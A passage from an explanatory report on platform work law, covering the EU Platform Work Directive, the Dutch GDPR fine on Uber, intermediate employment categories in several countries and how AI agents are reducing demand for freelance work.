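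Some people feared that governments would now set difficult conditions of their own. *Platform work directive*, a commentary in Social Europe, argues that a country cannot demand three, four or five criteria, partly because France and the platforms would not have resisted a text that allowed it. Their resistance shows what they feared, but the directive's wording is stronger evidence. It clearly rules out a list that makes claims harder, but it leaves the details of the presumption to each country, so a short list that is easy to meet might still be legal. An earlier article in Social Europe notes that Portugal and Croatia already used criteria. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide whether such lists are allowed.

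### What platforms may not do with data

The rules on algorithms cover systems that monitor people's work and systems that take or support decisions about them, such as who gets a job, what it pays and whether an account stays open. Because the rules include systems that only support decisions, a platform cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the software's suggestions.

Article 7 bans certain uses of data, and the bans apply from the start of recruitment. As in Italy's new rules, platforms may not use software to analyse people's emotions or private conversations, or to collect data about them when they are off duty. They may not predict whether someone will join a union or go on strike, or infer characteristics such as health, religion or migration status. A rider's consent does not lift these bans, because the preamble assumes that people who rely on a platform cannot freely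 refuse.

A platform may check a rider's selfie against an earlier photo of the same person, but it may not search a database of faces to find out who the person is. The selfie check lets platforms act against people who rent out their accounts, a practice that the preamble links to undocumented migrants and minors.

Platforms must also assess the risks that their systems pose to people's data. Article 8 requires them to ask the people affected for their views and to give the assessment to employees' representatives.

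### Information, human decisions and review

Under Article 9, platforms must tell people in writing which actions they monitor and which main factors their software uses, including the weight of each. They must also list the grounds for closing an account or refusing payment. People must receive this information by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions. In the Australian case of Umair Ayyub, Uber Eats introduced a minimum rating of 85% months before it told him, which would break Article 9 in the EU.

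People can also take their data with them, including ratings. A courier with thousands of good reviews could have one platform send them directly to another, but the second platform does not have to consider them.

Under Article 10, which covers oversight, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect people at least every two years, and it must involve employees' representatives. The staff who do this need the training and authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not punish them for using that authority. If the staff find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or, where appropriate, stop using it. Such an evaluation should detect problems like the one in Deliveroo's booking system in Bologna, which treated a strike like any other absence.

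Under Article 10(5), the strictest rule, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account, or take any other decision that does equivalent harm. The preamble defines a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account. Read literally, that covers the ten-minute lockouts that Uber's app once imposed on London drivers who refused too many trips, so a person would have to decide on each one. Platforms will probably argue that neither such a short pause nor a lower place in the queue for orders is a restriction.

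Article 10(5) has no exception like Italy's 72-hour block for security reasons. Italy can defend the block as a way to stop fraud quickly, but a rider who loses three days' income could argue that the decree falls short of the directive.

Article 11 gives people a right to an explanation of any decision that software takes or supports, and to a contact person who can discuss it with them. If the platform closes an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The person can ask for a review and must get a written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

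Article 11 does not apply to self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces, which has its own rules on giving reasons for decisions and handling complaints. Business users sell to consumers through the platform as part of their own business, such as an electrician who finds households through an app. A platform that wants to avoid human review therefore has some reason to describe its couriers as businesses with their own customers, which is close to what Uber argued in London.

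Some rights apply only to employees. Under Article 12, platforms must assess the risks of their software to employees' safety and health, and may not use it to put undue pressure on them. Article 13 requires platforms to consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing this software. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for this.

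| Right | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain uses of data (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Information about automated systems (Article 9) | Yes | Yes |
| Human decision on suspending or closing an account (Article 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, except business users |
| Private channel to contact colleagues and unions (Article 20) | Yes | Yes |
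| Protection from undue pressure by software (Article 12) | Yes | No |
| Consultation before systems change (Article 13) | Yes | No |
| Minimum wage and paid holiday | Under national law | No |

The division follows the directive's two legal bases. The rights that apply to everyone are based on the EU's power to protect personal data, and the others on its power over working conditions. A self-employed rider can find out how an app calculates delivery times, but cannot use Article 12 to object that the times encourage dangerous riding.

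### The Dutch fine on Uber

The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, has covered automated decisions about people since 2018, whatever their employment status. Its Article 22 bans decisions that software takes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

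On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers for low ratings and for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

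The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

Uber disputes part of the finding and is appealing. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), the company says that fraud suspensions were usually short and that software never closed accounts permanently without human review. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and excludes fraud suspensions. The authority has not published a total, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated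 driver blocking* (2026).

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. Uber may never pay the full amount. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of GDPR fines announced by May 2026. None of the money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, the group that helped them get their data, is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

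The case shows that drivers did not need employee status to be protected from automated suspension, but the fine came about six years after the complaint. The directive should make similar cases simpler. It removes the Article 22 exceptions for decisions to close or suspend accounts, and it sets deadlines in days or weeks for giving reasons and answering a complaint. Data protection authorities will enforce its Articles 7 to 11, with fines up to the same 4% limit.

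Neither law specifies how much a person has to do for a decision to count as human. In 2025 the Dutch authority proposed that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and use it when necessary. Uber Eats's reviewers in the Ayyub case, who could consider only five preset points, would probably fail that test.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. According to PPC Land, the new text would let a company rely on software alone even where a human could have made the decision. If it became law, platform workers would still be protected by Article 10(5) of the directive, but a warehouse employee dismissed by software would have less protection under the GDPR.

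### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers employers of every kind. It classifies AI as high-risk if a company uses it to hire people, assign tasks on the basis of their behaviour or personal traits, monitor their performance, or decide whether to promote them or end their contracts. This applies whether or not the workers are employees. Companies that use such systems must keep records, tell the workers concerned and assign competent people to oversee the systems.

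These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, exactly one year after the deadline for the Platform Work Directive. A ban on employers using AI to recognise workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

The AI Act also excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, so it may not cover some of the software that matters most to couriers, such as a program that closes every account with a rating below 85%. The directive and the GDPR apply to such a program whether or not it counts as AI.

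### Who met the deadline

Four countries transposed the directive on time, according to Stawiska (2026). Haász (2026) cites the same count and names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed all of these except Lithuania. Estonia was one of the four governments that had blocked the deal in 2024.

Haász reports that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published a plan. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Poland also missed the deadline, and an opinion piece, Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026), accuses the Polish government of refusing to face the problem.

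A courier in a country that missed the deadline to transpose the directive gains little for now, because people generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until it is transposed. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and in some cases people can claim damages from the government for the delay.

The Commission can take countries that miss a directive's deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for missing the December 2021 deadline to implement a directive on whistle-blowers. It fined Spain €6.8 million over a directive on parental and carers' leave, plus €19,700 a day, or about €7.2 million for a full year of further delay. These fines are small for a national budget, and the court imposes them years after the deadline.

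### Governments, platforms and unions

France resisted the presumption throughout the negotiations. It had set up its own system for self-employed drivers and couriers to negotiate with platforms, and it feared that a presumption would turn large numbers of them into employees. Its labour minister has said that France will be late in transposing the directive, and a bill is still in preparation. A survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux found that they earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the minimum wage. The medical charity Médecins du Monde published the survey, and couriers in contact with a charity may be worse off than others.

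On the day of the deadline, Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). For two years, the Commission has offered them workshops and an expert group.

When ministers agreed on the directive's text in 2024, Uber said the text kept the status quo, with countries and courts still deciding who is an employee. The company asked governments to protect platform workers while keeping them independent. In Eunews, the Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament described the platforms' lobbying against the directive as more aggressive than any seen there before.

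Littler calls the duty to consult workers' representatives onerous and says it does not fit how representation works in many countries. This is a fair practical point, since many platforms have never had elected representatives. The directive partly addresses it, because a platform without representatives only has to inform its employees directly and in writing.

Unions have wanted a presumption of employment from the start. After the deal collapsed in February 2024, the European Transport Workers' Federation's *800 days later member states slam door shut* listed what its members had lost, including the reversed burden of proof and a guarantee that the directive could only improve on existing law. Both are in the final text. Article 26 says that the directive is no valid reason to reduce existing protection. Unions may soon need that guarantee, since Stawiska reports their warnings that some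 governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

Fourteen Greek delivery unions sent the labour ministry's legislative committee a memorandum in October 2026 asking for stronger protections (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*). Accidents are among riders' main worries. At a European trade union meeting in Cyprus, one rider who earned €8 to €10 an hour before tax said the company would pay nothing after an accident (Thoughts of a European). The directive gives the self-employed no accident insurance, so the presumption would help that rider only if a court found direction and control.

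### The ILO convention

Similarly, the ILO's Convention No. 193 extends its rules on algorithms to the self-employed but guarantees a minimum wage only to employees. The directive sets no minimum pay for the self-employed either, so a courier who loses a status case would have no guaranteed pay unless national law provides it, even in an EU country that has ratified the convention. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify the convention as well as transpose the directive. Countries outside the EU, including Canada, Britain and Australia, could also ratify the convention.

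## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the laws described so far give judges or officials a test to apply, such as an income share or a degree of control. South Korea's government instead lists occupations. People in these occupations, called special-type workers in Korea, get work accident insurance even though they are not employees.

### South Korea's list of occupations

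Kim et al. date the rules to 2008 in *Industrial Accident Compensation Insurance*. By 2016 the list included insurance sellers, visiting teachers, golf caddies, parcel couriers and drivers of concrete mixers. A caddy had to work regularly for one company and without helpers, but did not have to show that the golf club controlled her or provided a certain share of her income. Cherry and Aloisi called the benefits meagre and found the choice of occupations hard to justify, tracing that choice to union politics after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s.

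A list is easy to apply, but people in a new kind of job have no cover until the government adds that job. In July 2020 it added five occupations, including door-to-door sellers and some truck owners. Kim Bo-kyung reported that the government expected about 274,000 people to benefit, with company and worker each paying half the premium. Software freelancers, an estimated 66,000 people, became the 15th occupation on the list, according to Asia Economy's *66,000 Software Freelancers Designated as 'Special Employment'... Eligible for Industrial Accident Benefits*. Special-type workers became eligible for unemployment insurance in July 2021 (Moon, in *Special Employment Workers Including Delivery Drivers*).

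The rule about working for one company shut out riders who used two apps, much as Germany's income threshold does. The government abolished it in July 2023, 15 years after the scheme began. Asia Economy's *After Abolishing the 'Exclusivity' of Industrial Accident Insurance... New Subscribers Soar* reports that the number of insured people rose 48% within five months, from 805,000 to about 1.19 million. But the government extended coverage at the same time, for example to all owners of general freight trucks, so the figures don't show how many of the newcomers had been excluded for having several clients.

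### Ten laws side by side

The last three columns of the table use the intervals from the first section. The second interval starts with the statute, unless the statute is older than the apps. In that case, it starts with the claim in the leading app case, or in Ontario with the couriers' vote. A dash means there is nothing to count.

| Law | Who qualifies | Income from one client | Main rights | People | Practice to statute | Claim or statute to ruling | Ruling to changed conduct |
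|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1972–77 | Economically dependent, closer to employee than contractor | No fixed share | Collective bargaining | Unknown | 7 years | 6 months | Foodora left |
| Italy, 1973 | Continuous, coordinated, mainly personal work | No fixed share | Labour courts; employment rules since 2016 if the client organises the work | 400,000 to 1.5 million in the mid-2000s | Up to 42 years | 4 years | Incomplete after almost 7 years |
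| Germany, 1974 | Economically dependent, with an employee's need for protection | Over 50%, or a third in the media | Paid holiday, collective agreements | Unknown | Unknown | 2 years 5 months | Unknown |
| UK, 1996 | Works personally for a firm that is not a client or customer | No fixed share | Minimum wage, paid holiday | Unknown | Unknown | 5 to 6 years | 1 month, in part |
| Spain, 2007 | Works independently and meets five conditions | 75% | Unpaid time off, compensation | 7,269 in 2023 | At least 6 years | 2 years 9 months | Over 4 years |
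| South Korea, 2008 | Listed occupations | One company only, until 2023 | Accident and unemployment insurance | 1.19 million | Unknown | No final ruling | – |
| California, 2020 | App drivers and couriers free to choose hours and jobs | No fixed share | Pay floor for engaged time | 800,000 ride-hailing drivers | 7 years | 3 years 8 months | – |
| Australia, 2024 | Platform workers with two of three signs of weakness | No fixed share | Pay orders, protection of accounts | Tens of thousands to 250,000 in delivery | 7 years | 2 years, to the first pay order | 6 days |
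| Singapore, 2024 | Drivers and couriers under a platform's control | No fixed share | Pension contributions, injury insurance | 70,000 | 3 years 1 month | – | – |
| EU directive, 2024 | Platform workers under direction and control | No fixed share | Presumption of employment, rules on software | 43 million forecast to do platform work in 2025 | 5 years | None yet | – |

The first interval is the hardest to date, because nobody records when a new way of working begins. Canada's seven years run from Arthurs's article in 1965 to the first of the new laws in 1972. Australia's run from the first unfair dismissal claims in 2017 to the 2024 Act, and California's from the main suit over Uber drivers in 2013 to Proposition 22 in 2020. In all three places the practice began before the starting date, so seven years is a minimum. Spain's six years start with the 2001 figure in the law's preamble. Italy's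 42 years, from the 1973 law to the 2015 decree, are a maximum, because firms could not relabel employees as collaborators before the status existed.

The EU's five years run from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the transposition deadline in December 2026. Agreeing on the directive took two years and ten months of that. Platform workers in the 23 countries that missed the deadline are still waiting for the directive to be written into national law.

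The figures in the "People" column also depend on how each category is designed. Spain can count its TRADE workers because they must register, and Italy, South Korea and Singapore can count theirs because somebody pays a contribution for them. Canada, Germany and Britain leave a person's status open until there is a dispute, so they have only estimates or no figures.

### The proposal for an "independent worker"

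The United States has no national category between employee and independent contractor. The best-known argument for creating one is *A Proposal for Modernizing Labor Laws for Twenty-First-Century Work* (2015), by Seth Harris, a former deputy labor secretary, and Alan Krueger, an economist who had advised President Obama.

Their "independent worker" finds customers through an intermediary, such as Uber or a taxi company. To estimate how many people did this online, they started with about 400,000 Uber drivers and scaled up using Google searches. All the other apps together drew 48.5% as many searches as Uber, which gives 400,000 × 1.485, or roughly 600,000 people (0.4% of American employment). This method is rough because most people who search for a delivery app probably want to order food, not work for the app.

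The argument rests on three premises:

1. Some work fits neither of the two existing statuses.
2. The hours of such work cannot be assigned to any one firm.
3. Some of an employee's rights are better than none.

Independent workers could bargain collectively without breaking competition law, and would have the same protection against discrimination as employees. The intermediary would withhold their income tax and pay half of their payroll taxes, as employers do. It could also buy group insurance for them without a court treating this as a sign that it employs them. They would have no right to the minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance, and accident insurance would be optional.

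### Does some work fit neither status?

Harris and Krueger point out that Uber drivers decide whether and when to work, like contractors, while the company sets the fare and can remove them from the platform, like an employer. A survey of food delivery riders in China seems to support their point. *In search of quasi-subordinate workers in China* (2025) sorted 7,680 riders by how much they depended on platform work for income and how much control they had over their hours and tasks. About 19% fitted either "employee" or "independent worker", and the other 6,200 or so fell in between.

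However, a rider whose survey answers fall between employee and contractor can still be an employee in law. The survey puts people in its middle group if they answer like an employee on some questions and like a contractor on others, whereas a court has to weigh the same facts and decide which category applies. Spain's Supreme Court accepted several facts in Glovo's favour and still ruled that the rider was an employee. The survey also counted income from all platform work together, so a rider who works for three apps could be "dependent" in China but not in Germany.

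Conflicting judgments are also weak evidence that platform work falls between employment and self-employment. Aloisi (2020), in *Platform Work in the EU*, lists a Belgian tribunal that considered Uber drivers self-employed and a French supreme court ruling that reclassified one as an employee. In 2019, Madrid's High Court ruled both ways on whether Glovo riders were employees. These workers may be hard to classify because their work is in between, or because the test is vague and companies write contracts to exploit it. Cherry and Aloisi think both happen.

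The premise holds best for people who are economically dependent without being subordinate, such as a translator who gets every job from one platform but sets her own prices. Harris and Krueger describe nearly the opposite group, independent workers who do not depend on any single company but whose prices are set or capped by an intermediary. A German employee-like person depends on one client and is largely free to decide how to work. Both categories would be called "the third category" in most policy debates, but they cover mostly different people.

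### Whose hours are they?

Harris and Krueger imagine a driver with Uber open on one phone and Lyft on another, waiting for a passenger. American law requires employers to pay for waiting time only if they restrict what the employee can do during it. This driver can take a nap or drive her children to school, so Harris and Krueger think the time is probably her own. If a court disagreed, no existing rule would determine which company owed her wages. They conclude that rights based on hours, such as the minimum wage, make no sense for this work.

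The example does not fully support that conclusion. They grant that an app can time a trip more easily than a clock can, but argue that the driver works for the passenger during the trip. The UK Supreme Court rejected the same argument from Uber in 2021. California, British Columbia, Ontario and Australia have set minimum pay for engaged time, so these hours can clearly be measured and charged to a company.

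Waiting time is harder to assign, but a law could divide it between the companies. Suppose a driver is logged in to both apps for ten hours and spends four on Uber trips, two on Lyft trips and four waiting. If the companies shared the waiting time in proportion to trip time, Uber would owe 2 hours 40 minutes and Lyft 1 hour 20 minutes. Uber would then pay for 6 hours 40 minutes in total, and Lyft for 3 hours 20 minutes. Singapore already divides pension contributions among platforms in a similar way, based on how much each paid the worker.

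A platform could fairly object that it cannot tell a waiting driver from a sleeping one. It might respond by limiting how many drivers can log in, and rivals would have to exchange data every week. These are reasons to pay less for waiting time, or to pay for it only if drivers accept most of the trips they are offered. They don't justify denying drivers the minimum wage for the six hours on the road.

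### Partial rights and the cost gap

Whether an intermediate category helps workers depends on what status they would otherwise have. A self-employed Canadian truck owner who becomes a dependent contractor gains the right to bargain collectively. An Italian clerk whom a firm relabelled as a collaborator lost most of an employee's rights. Both countries had an intermediate category, so its existence cannot explain the difference.

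The cost to the firm explains more of the difference in how widely the middle status is used. In the 2003 example, an Italian collaborator cost 23% less per week worked than an employee. A Canadian firm could not avoid a union by changing the contract. In Germany, employee-like status makes a freelancer about 8% more expensive, and in Spain an ordinary freelancer gives a client everything a TRADE contract would, for less. Firms seem to choose the cheapest status they can defend, so they use the middle one widely only when it meets that test.

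Canada and Italy are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. Canadian firms can still save on the minimum wage and overtime by using contractors. A Canadian labour board decides after the fact who is a dependent contractor, whereas an Italian firm could offer a collaborator's contract on the first day. Britain would be a useful third case, with a gap of about 11% between employees and limb (b) workers, but nobody knows how many people British firms have moved from one category to the other.

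Harris and Krueger saw the danger and wanted the new status to be neutral, so that no firm would gain an advantage by moving people into it. Their rule on payroll taxes would have achieved this for social contributions. An American employer pays 7.65% of wages, or US$1,530 on US$20,000, and the intermediary would pay the same. In the Italian example, the client paid less than half of what an employer did.

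Leaving out the minimum wage reopens the gap for the lowest-paid workers. In the example of one hour's driving in California, the company owed a third less under Proposition 22 than for an employee, even though Proposition 22 has a pay floor, which Harris and Krueger's plan lacks. They accept that their principles can conflict, and here the principle that hours can't be measured takes priority over neutrality.

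### Employee status as the default

Cherry and Aloisi argue that "three categories create more room for mischief than two". When there are only two, a firm that wants to avoid employing its drivers has to defend the claim that they run their own businesses. A third category gives the firm a middle status that is easier to defend and still cheaper than employment. They also ask which of an employee's rights gig workers could do without. The minimum wage seems a poor candidate, since low pay is one of these workers' main complaints.

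They would presume that anyone who works more than a certain number of hours for a platform is an employee, and let genuine businesses opt out under simple standards. People who proofread for an hour a month, or share a car on the way to work, would stay outside employment law. Their earlier summary, Oxford Law Blogs' *A Third Employment Category for On-Demand Workers?*, suggests the threshold could be an income level instead.

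Cherry and Aloisi are a little unfair in reporting that Harris and Krueger's proposal would make all gig workers independent workers by default. Harris and Krueger wrote that they did not advocate this for every worker on every app. The two sides are also closer than they appear in the debate, because Cherry and Aloisi say that if there must be a third category, it should be like Canada's.

Their own proposal has a threshold that firms could exploit. If employment began at ten hours a week, a platform could cap most people at nine. A default of employee status would also do little for the translator or the truck owner, because a company could honestly show that they are independent.

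The other common objection is that employment would destroy the business. Harris and Krueger called it a possible "existential threat" to this kind of work. OnLabor's *Do We Need an Independent Worker Category* replies that a business model unable to comply with the law may not deserve protection. The evidence is mixed. Foodora left Canada after losing its case, and Deliveroo left Spain after the Rider Law. But Just Eat employed its Spanish riders, and Glovo eventually did too, so app-based food delivery continues in Spain. In California, the platforms' ballot measure ended the default of employee status for their drivers within a year.

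### South Korea considers both answers

South Korea's government wants to pass a presumption of employment and a separate law for people outside employment law by the end of 2026. Delivery riders, caddies and insurance agents currently have to prove that they are employees (Jung 2026, *8 in 10 workers back broader labor protections for freelancers, platform workers*). Under one of the bills, the company would have to prove that it did not direct the person, that the work lay outside its usual business, and that the person ran an independent business (Lee Yong-min 2026, *이강일 의원 “‘가짜 3.3 계약’ 꼼수 막는다”*). These are essentially the three parts of California's ABC test. The presumption would not apply in criminal cases.

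The separate law, the Basic Act for Working People, has drawn more criticism from workers than from companies. Kim Yu-kyung, a labour attorney, writes in *일하는 사람 기본법으로 제2의 오요안나 못 막는다* (2026) that the draft would bar clients from ending a contract without "reasonable grounds", but a freelancer who disputed the grounds could only ask for mediation, which fails if the company refuses to take part. The draft also gives no right to severance pay, however long the person has worked there.

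Kim expects companies to use the Act as a refuge, and cites South Korea's unemployment insurance for artists as an example. When it was created, broadcasters enrolled scriptwriters who, in Kim's view, were plainly employees. The enrolment then kept coming up as a factor when writers went to court over their status. If Kim is right, an intermediate category can weaken a claim to employment even if the statute contains no such rule. Kim is a lawyer for one side and gives no figures.

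At a meeting in October, Kim Ju-hwan, a designated driver who takes people home in their own cars after they have been drinking, said that people like him needed the minimum wage, not a declaration about fair pay (Choi 2026, *'노동 약자 별도 법으로 보호하자'는 여야…당사자들 "노동법 놔두고 왜?"*). On the same day, the two main parties held a joint forum on the legislation. One speaker, Song Myung-jin of a mutual aid association for platform workers and freelancers, supported the Basic Act on the conditions that parliament pass the presumption with it and that the Act state that companies may not use it to avoid employment law (Kim Min-ah 2026, *여야, 플랫폼 노동 안전망 입법 속도…"정기국회 내 성과"*).

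Song's conditions answer much of Cherry and Aloisi's objection. If the presumption comes first, the Basic Act covers only people whom a company has proved to be independent. If parliament passes the Basic Act alone, a broadcaster can cite it whenever a freelancer asks for more than it provides.

Employers object mainly to the presumption. Na Kyung-won, an opposition member of parliament, warns that firms will stop hiring freelancers to avoid the legal risk. In the survey that Jung reports, 79% of 1,000 employed adults supported it, but people who already have jobs are not the ones who would lose freelance work. Some platform workers also fear losing their freedom to choose jobs, according to Noh (2026), in *프리랜서·배달기사도 일단 근로자?*

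### Slow statutes and quicker courts

On 3 July 2026 the Seoul High Court ruled that a delivery rider was an employee under the existing Labor Standards Act, the first such ruling in South Korea. The Korea Times' *Court recognizes employee status of delivery riders for 1st time* (2026) reports that the judges wanted separate legislation on platform work, but thought courts should meanwhile interpret the existing law flexibly.

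Judges in Britain, Spain and Germany have applied old employment tests to app-based work. The British Supreme Court classified Uber's drivers using wording from 1986. Spain's Supreme Court cited its own rulings of 1979 and 1986, and Germany's Federal Labour Court relied on its long-standing concept of personal dependence. They did not need a statute about apps, because the old tests were vague enough to include ratings and incentives as forms of control.

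| Leading case | Claim | Final ruling | Time | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foodora couriers, Ontario | August 2019 | February 2020 | 6 months | Pay and conditions, because the company left |
| Crowdworker, Germany | Mid-2018 | December 2020 | 2 years 5 months | His back pay, and apps without levels |
| Glovo rider, Spain | December 2017 | September 2020 | 2 years 9 months | Apps without scores or slots |
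| Uber drivers, Britain | 2015 | February 2021 | 5 to 6 years | Who pays for waiting with several apps open |
| Deliveroo riders, Britain | November 2016 | 2023 | About 7 years | Riders who cannot send a substitute |

Aloisi's list of cases gives the Uber claim a 2015 number but no month, so the figure is a range. The Ontario case was by far the fastest, probably because a specialist board heard it once and no appeal followed. The other cases went through two or three lower levels first.

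Courts therefore applied the law to the apps even where legislation was slow. In Spain, the ruling also sped up legislation, as the government, unions and employers agreed on the Rider Law six months later. Germany, by contrast, still had no draft bill on platform work almost six years after its crowdworker ruling.

Legislating early does not keep disputes out of court either. France gave self-employed platform workers accident cover, training and the right to strike in August 2016, long before its neighbours acted. Aloisi quotes a description of this law as "an attempt to create a third status without actually naming it". A second law in 2019 would have protected platforms that adopted a social charter from misclassification claims, but the Constitutional Council struck that part down. In March 2020, the Court of Cassation held that an Uber driver was an employee.

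Courts are worse at reaching everyone else. Harris and Krueger argued in 2015 that judges could not give independent workers a full set of rights, because judges can only put a person into a status that already exists. The cases support this, and they also show that one ruling settles little for people on other apps. The British ruling on Uber bound every lower court, yet Bolt's drivers had to bring their own case, which they won three years and nine months after Uber's. Singapore's Act, by contrast, covered about 70,000 people at once.

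## When AI agents take over the work

The laws described so far regulate how companies treat the people who work for them, but they offer much less protection when a company needs fewer people because an AI system does part of the work. An employee who loses a job this way is usually entitled to notice, and often to redundancy pay and unemployment benefit. People in an intermediate category have only some of these rights, and a client can often avoid even those by ordering less work without ending the contract.

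### Freelancers since 2022

Such changes appear early on freelance platforms. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* describes Upwork, one of the largest platforms, as a spot market for short-term projects, so a client who needs less writing posts fewer jobs.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, compared translators on a large freelance platform with similar freelancers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT hardly affected. Between the six months before ChatGPT's release and the period from January to October 2023, the number of translation jobs that translators accepted fell by 9.0% relative to the design freelancers, and their earnings from those jobs fell by 29.7%. The earnings figure is less certain because translators on the platform took no translation job in about four months out of five, and percentage changes are hard to define when most values are zero.

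Web developers gained over the same period, with 6.4% more jobs and 66.5% higher earnings. Qiao and colleagues think each occupation has an inflection point, before which better AI makes freelancers more productive and after which each improvement takes work away from them. When they compared the effects of the first ChatGPT with those of GPT-4, some occupations had moved from gain to loss and none had moved the other way.

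Other studies of the same period also found falling demand for writing and translation. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites Demirci and colleagues, who found that job posts for writing and coding that software could automate fell 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell 20% to 50% on online platforms. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest falls in short-term jobs.

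Experience gave freelancers little protection from generative AI. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost jobs and earnings. One of the three says in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* that top performers had the largest setbacks.

The effects on employees look smaller so far. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects below 1% in Denmark, although American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%. Part of the difference between employees and freelancers may be legal. A Danish firm that needs less writing from its staff still has to pay them until it dismisses them, while a freelancer's client can stop buying the same day.

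*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent data, and compares what people do with ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. Chin, Kala and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the findings. Posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Categories of work that people often do with ChatGPT tended to lose share on Upwork while the rest gained, but 20 of the 63 categories did not fit this pattern. Fixed-price jobs that involved AI had budgets about 52% higher than comparable jobs without it.

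These figures are shares of all posts, so a category can gain share while the number of jobs falls. Web development lost almost two percentage points of Upwork's posts in the year to early 2026, more than any other category, which suggests that the web developers' gains may not have lasted. But mobile development gained slightly more than web development lost, so some clients may just have started asking for a different kind of programming.

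### Less work without a dismissal

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used spending data from Ramp, a business payments company, to study firms that had bought freelance labour online in early 2022. More than half of them bought none in the second quarter of 2025. Some would have stopped anyway as their needs changed, so Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had hardly used them. Among the heaviest users, each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by only three cents of extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. For the next-heaviest group, it was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure lies between the two.

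Many clients keep hiring freelancers but pay them less. Hasan interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh in 2025. One of them, who works in search engine optimisation, said clients answered her quotes with "I can do this with AI, too". That reply could lower the price even if the client never used AI. Another freelancer described an informal rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, and said people now charged one to three. He blamed new freelancers first, and then templates and AI. Only three of the 30 described price pressure directly, so the interviews show how it happens but not how often.

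Sometimes the human keeps the hardest part of the job. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60% to 70% of a project with AI tools, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer for the rest.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that measures how much of a job AI can finish alone. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth US$144,000 in total, or US$600 on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators compare the AI's result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI did at least as well. The best agent at first scored 2.5%, or six projects. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude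 Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, while the other models in the same table reached 21.3% at most.

This does not mean that 41% of freelancers will lose their work. Clients still have to write the brief, supply the files and check the result, and many would rather pay someone to do that. But the index could also understate the effect on freelancers, because it counts an AI result as a failure even if it is only slightly worse than the professional's. A client who can get that result for a few dollars may accept it, or may pay a freelancer US$100 to correct it.

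### Drivers and driverless taxis

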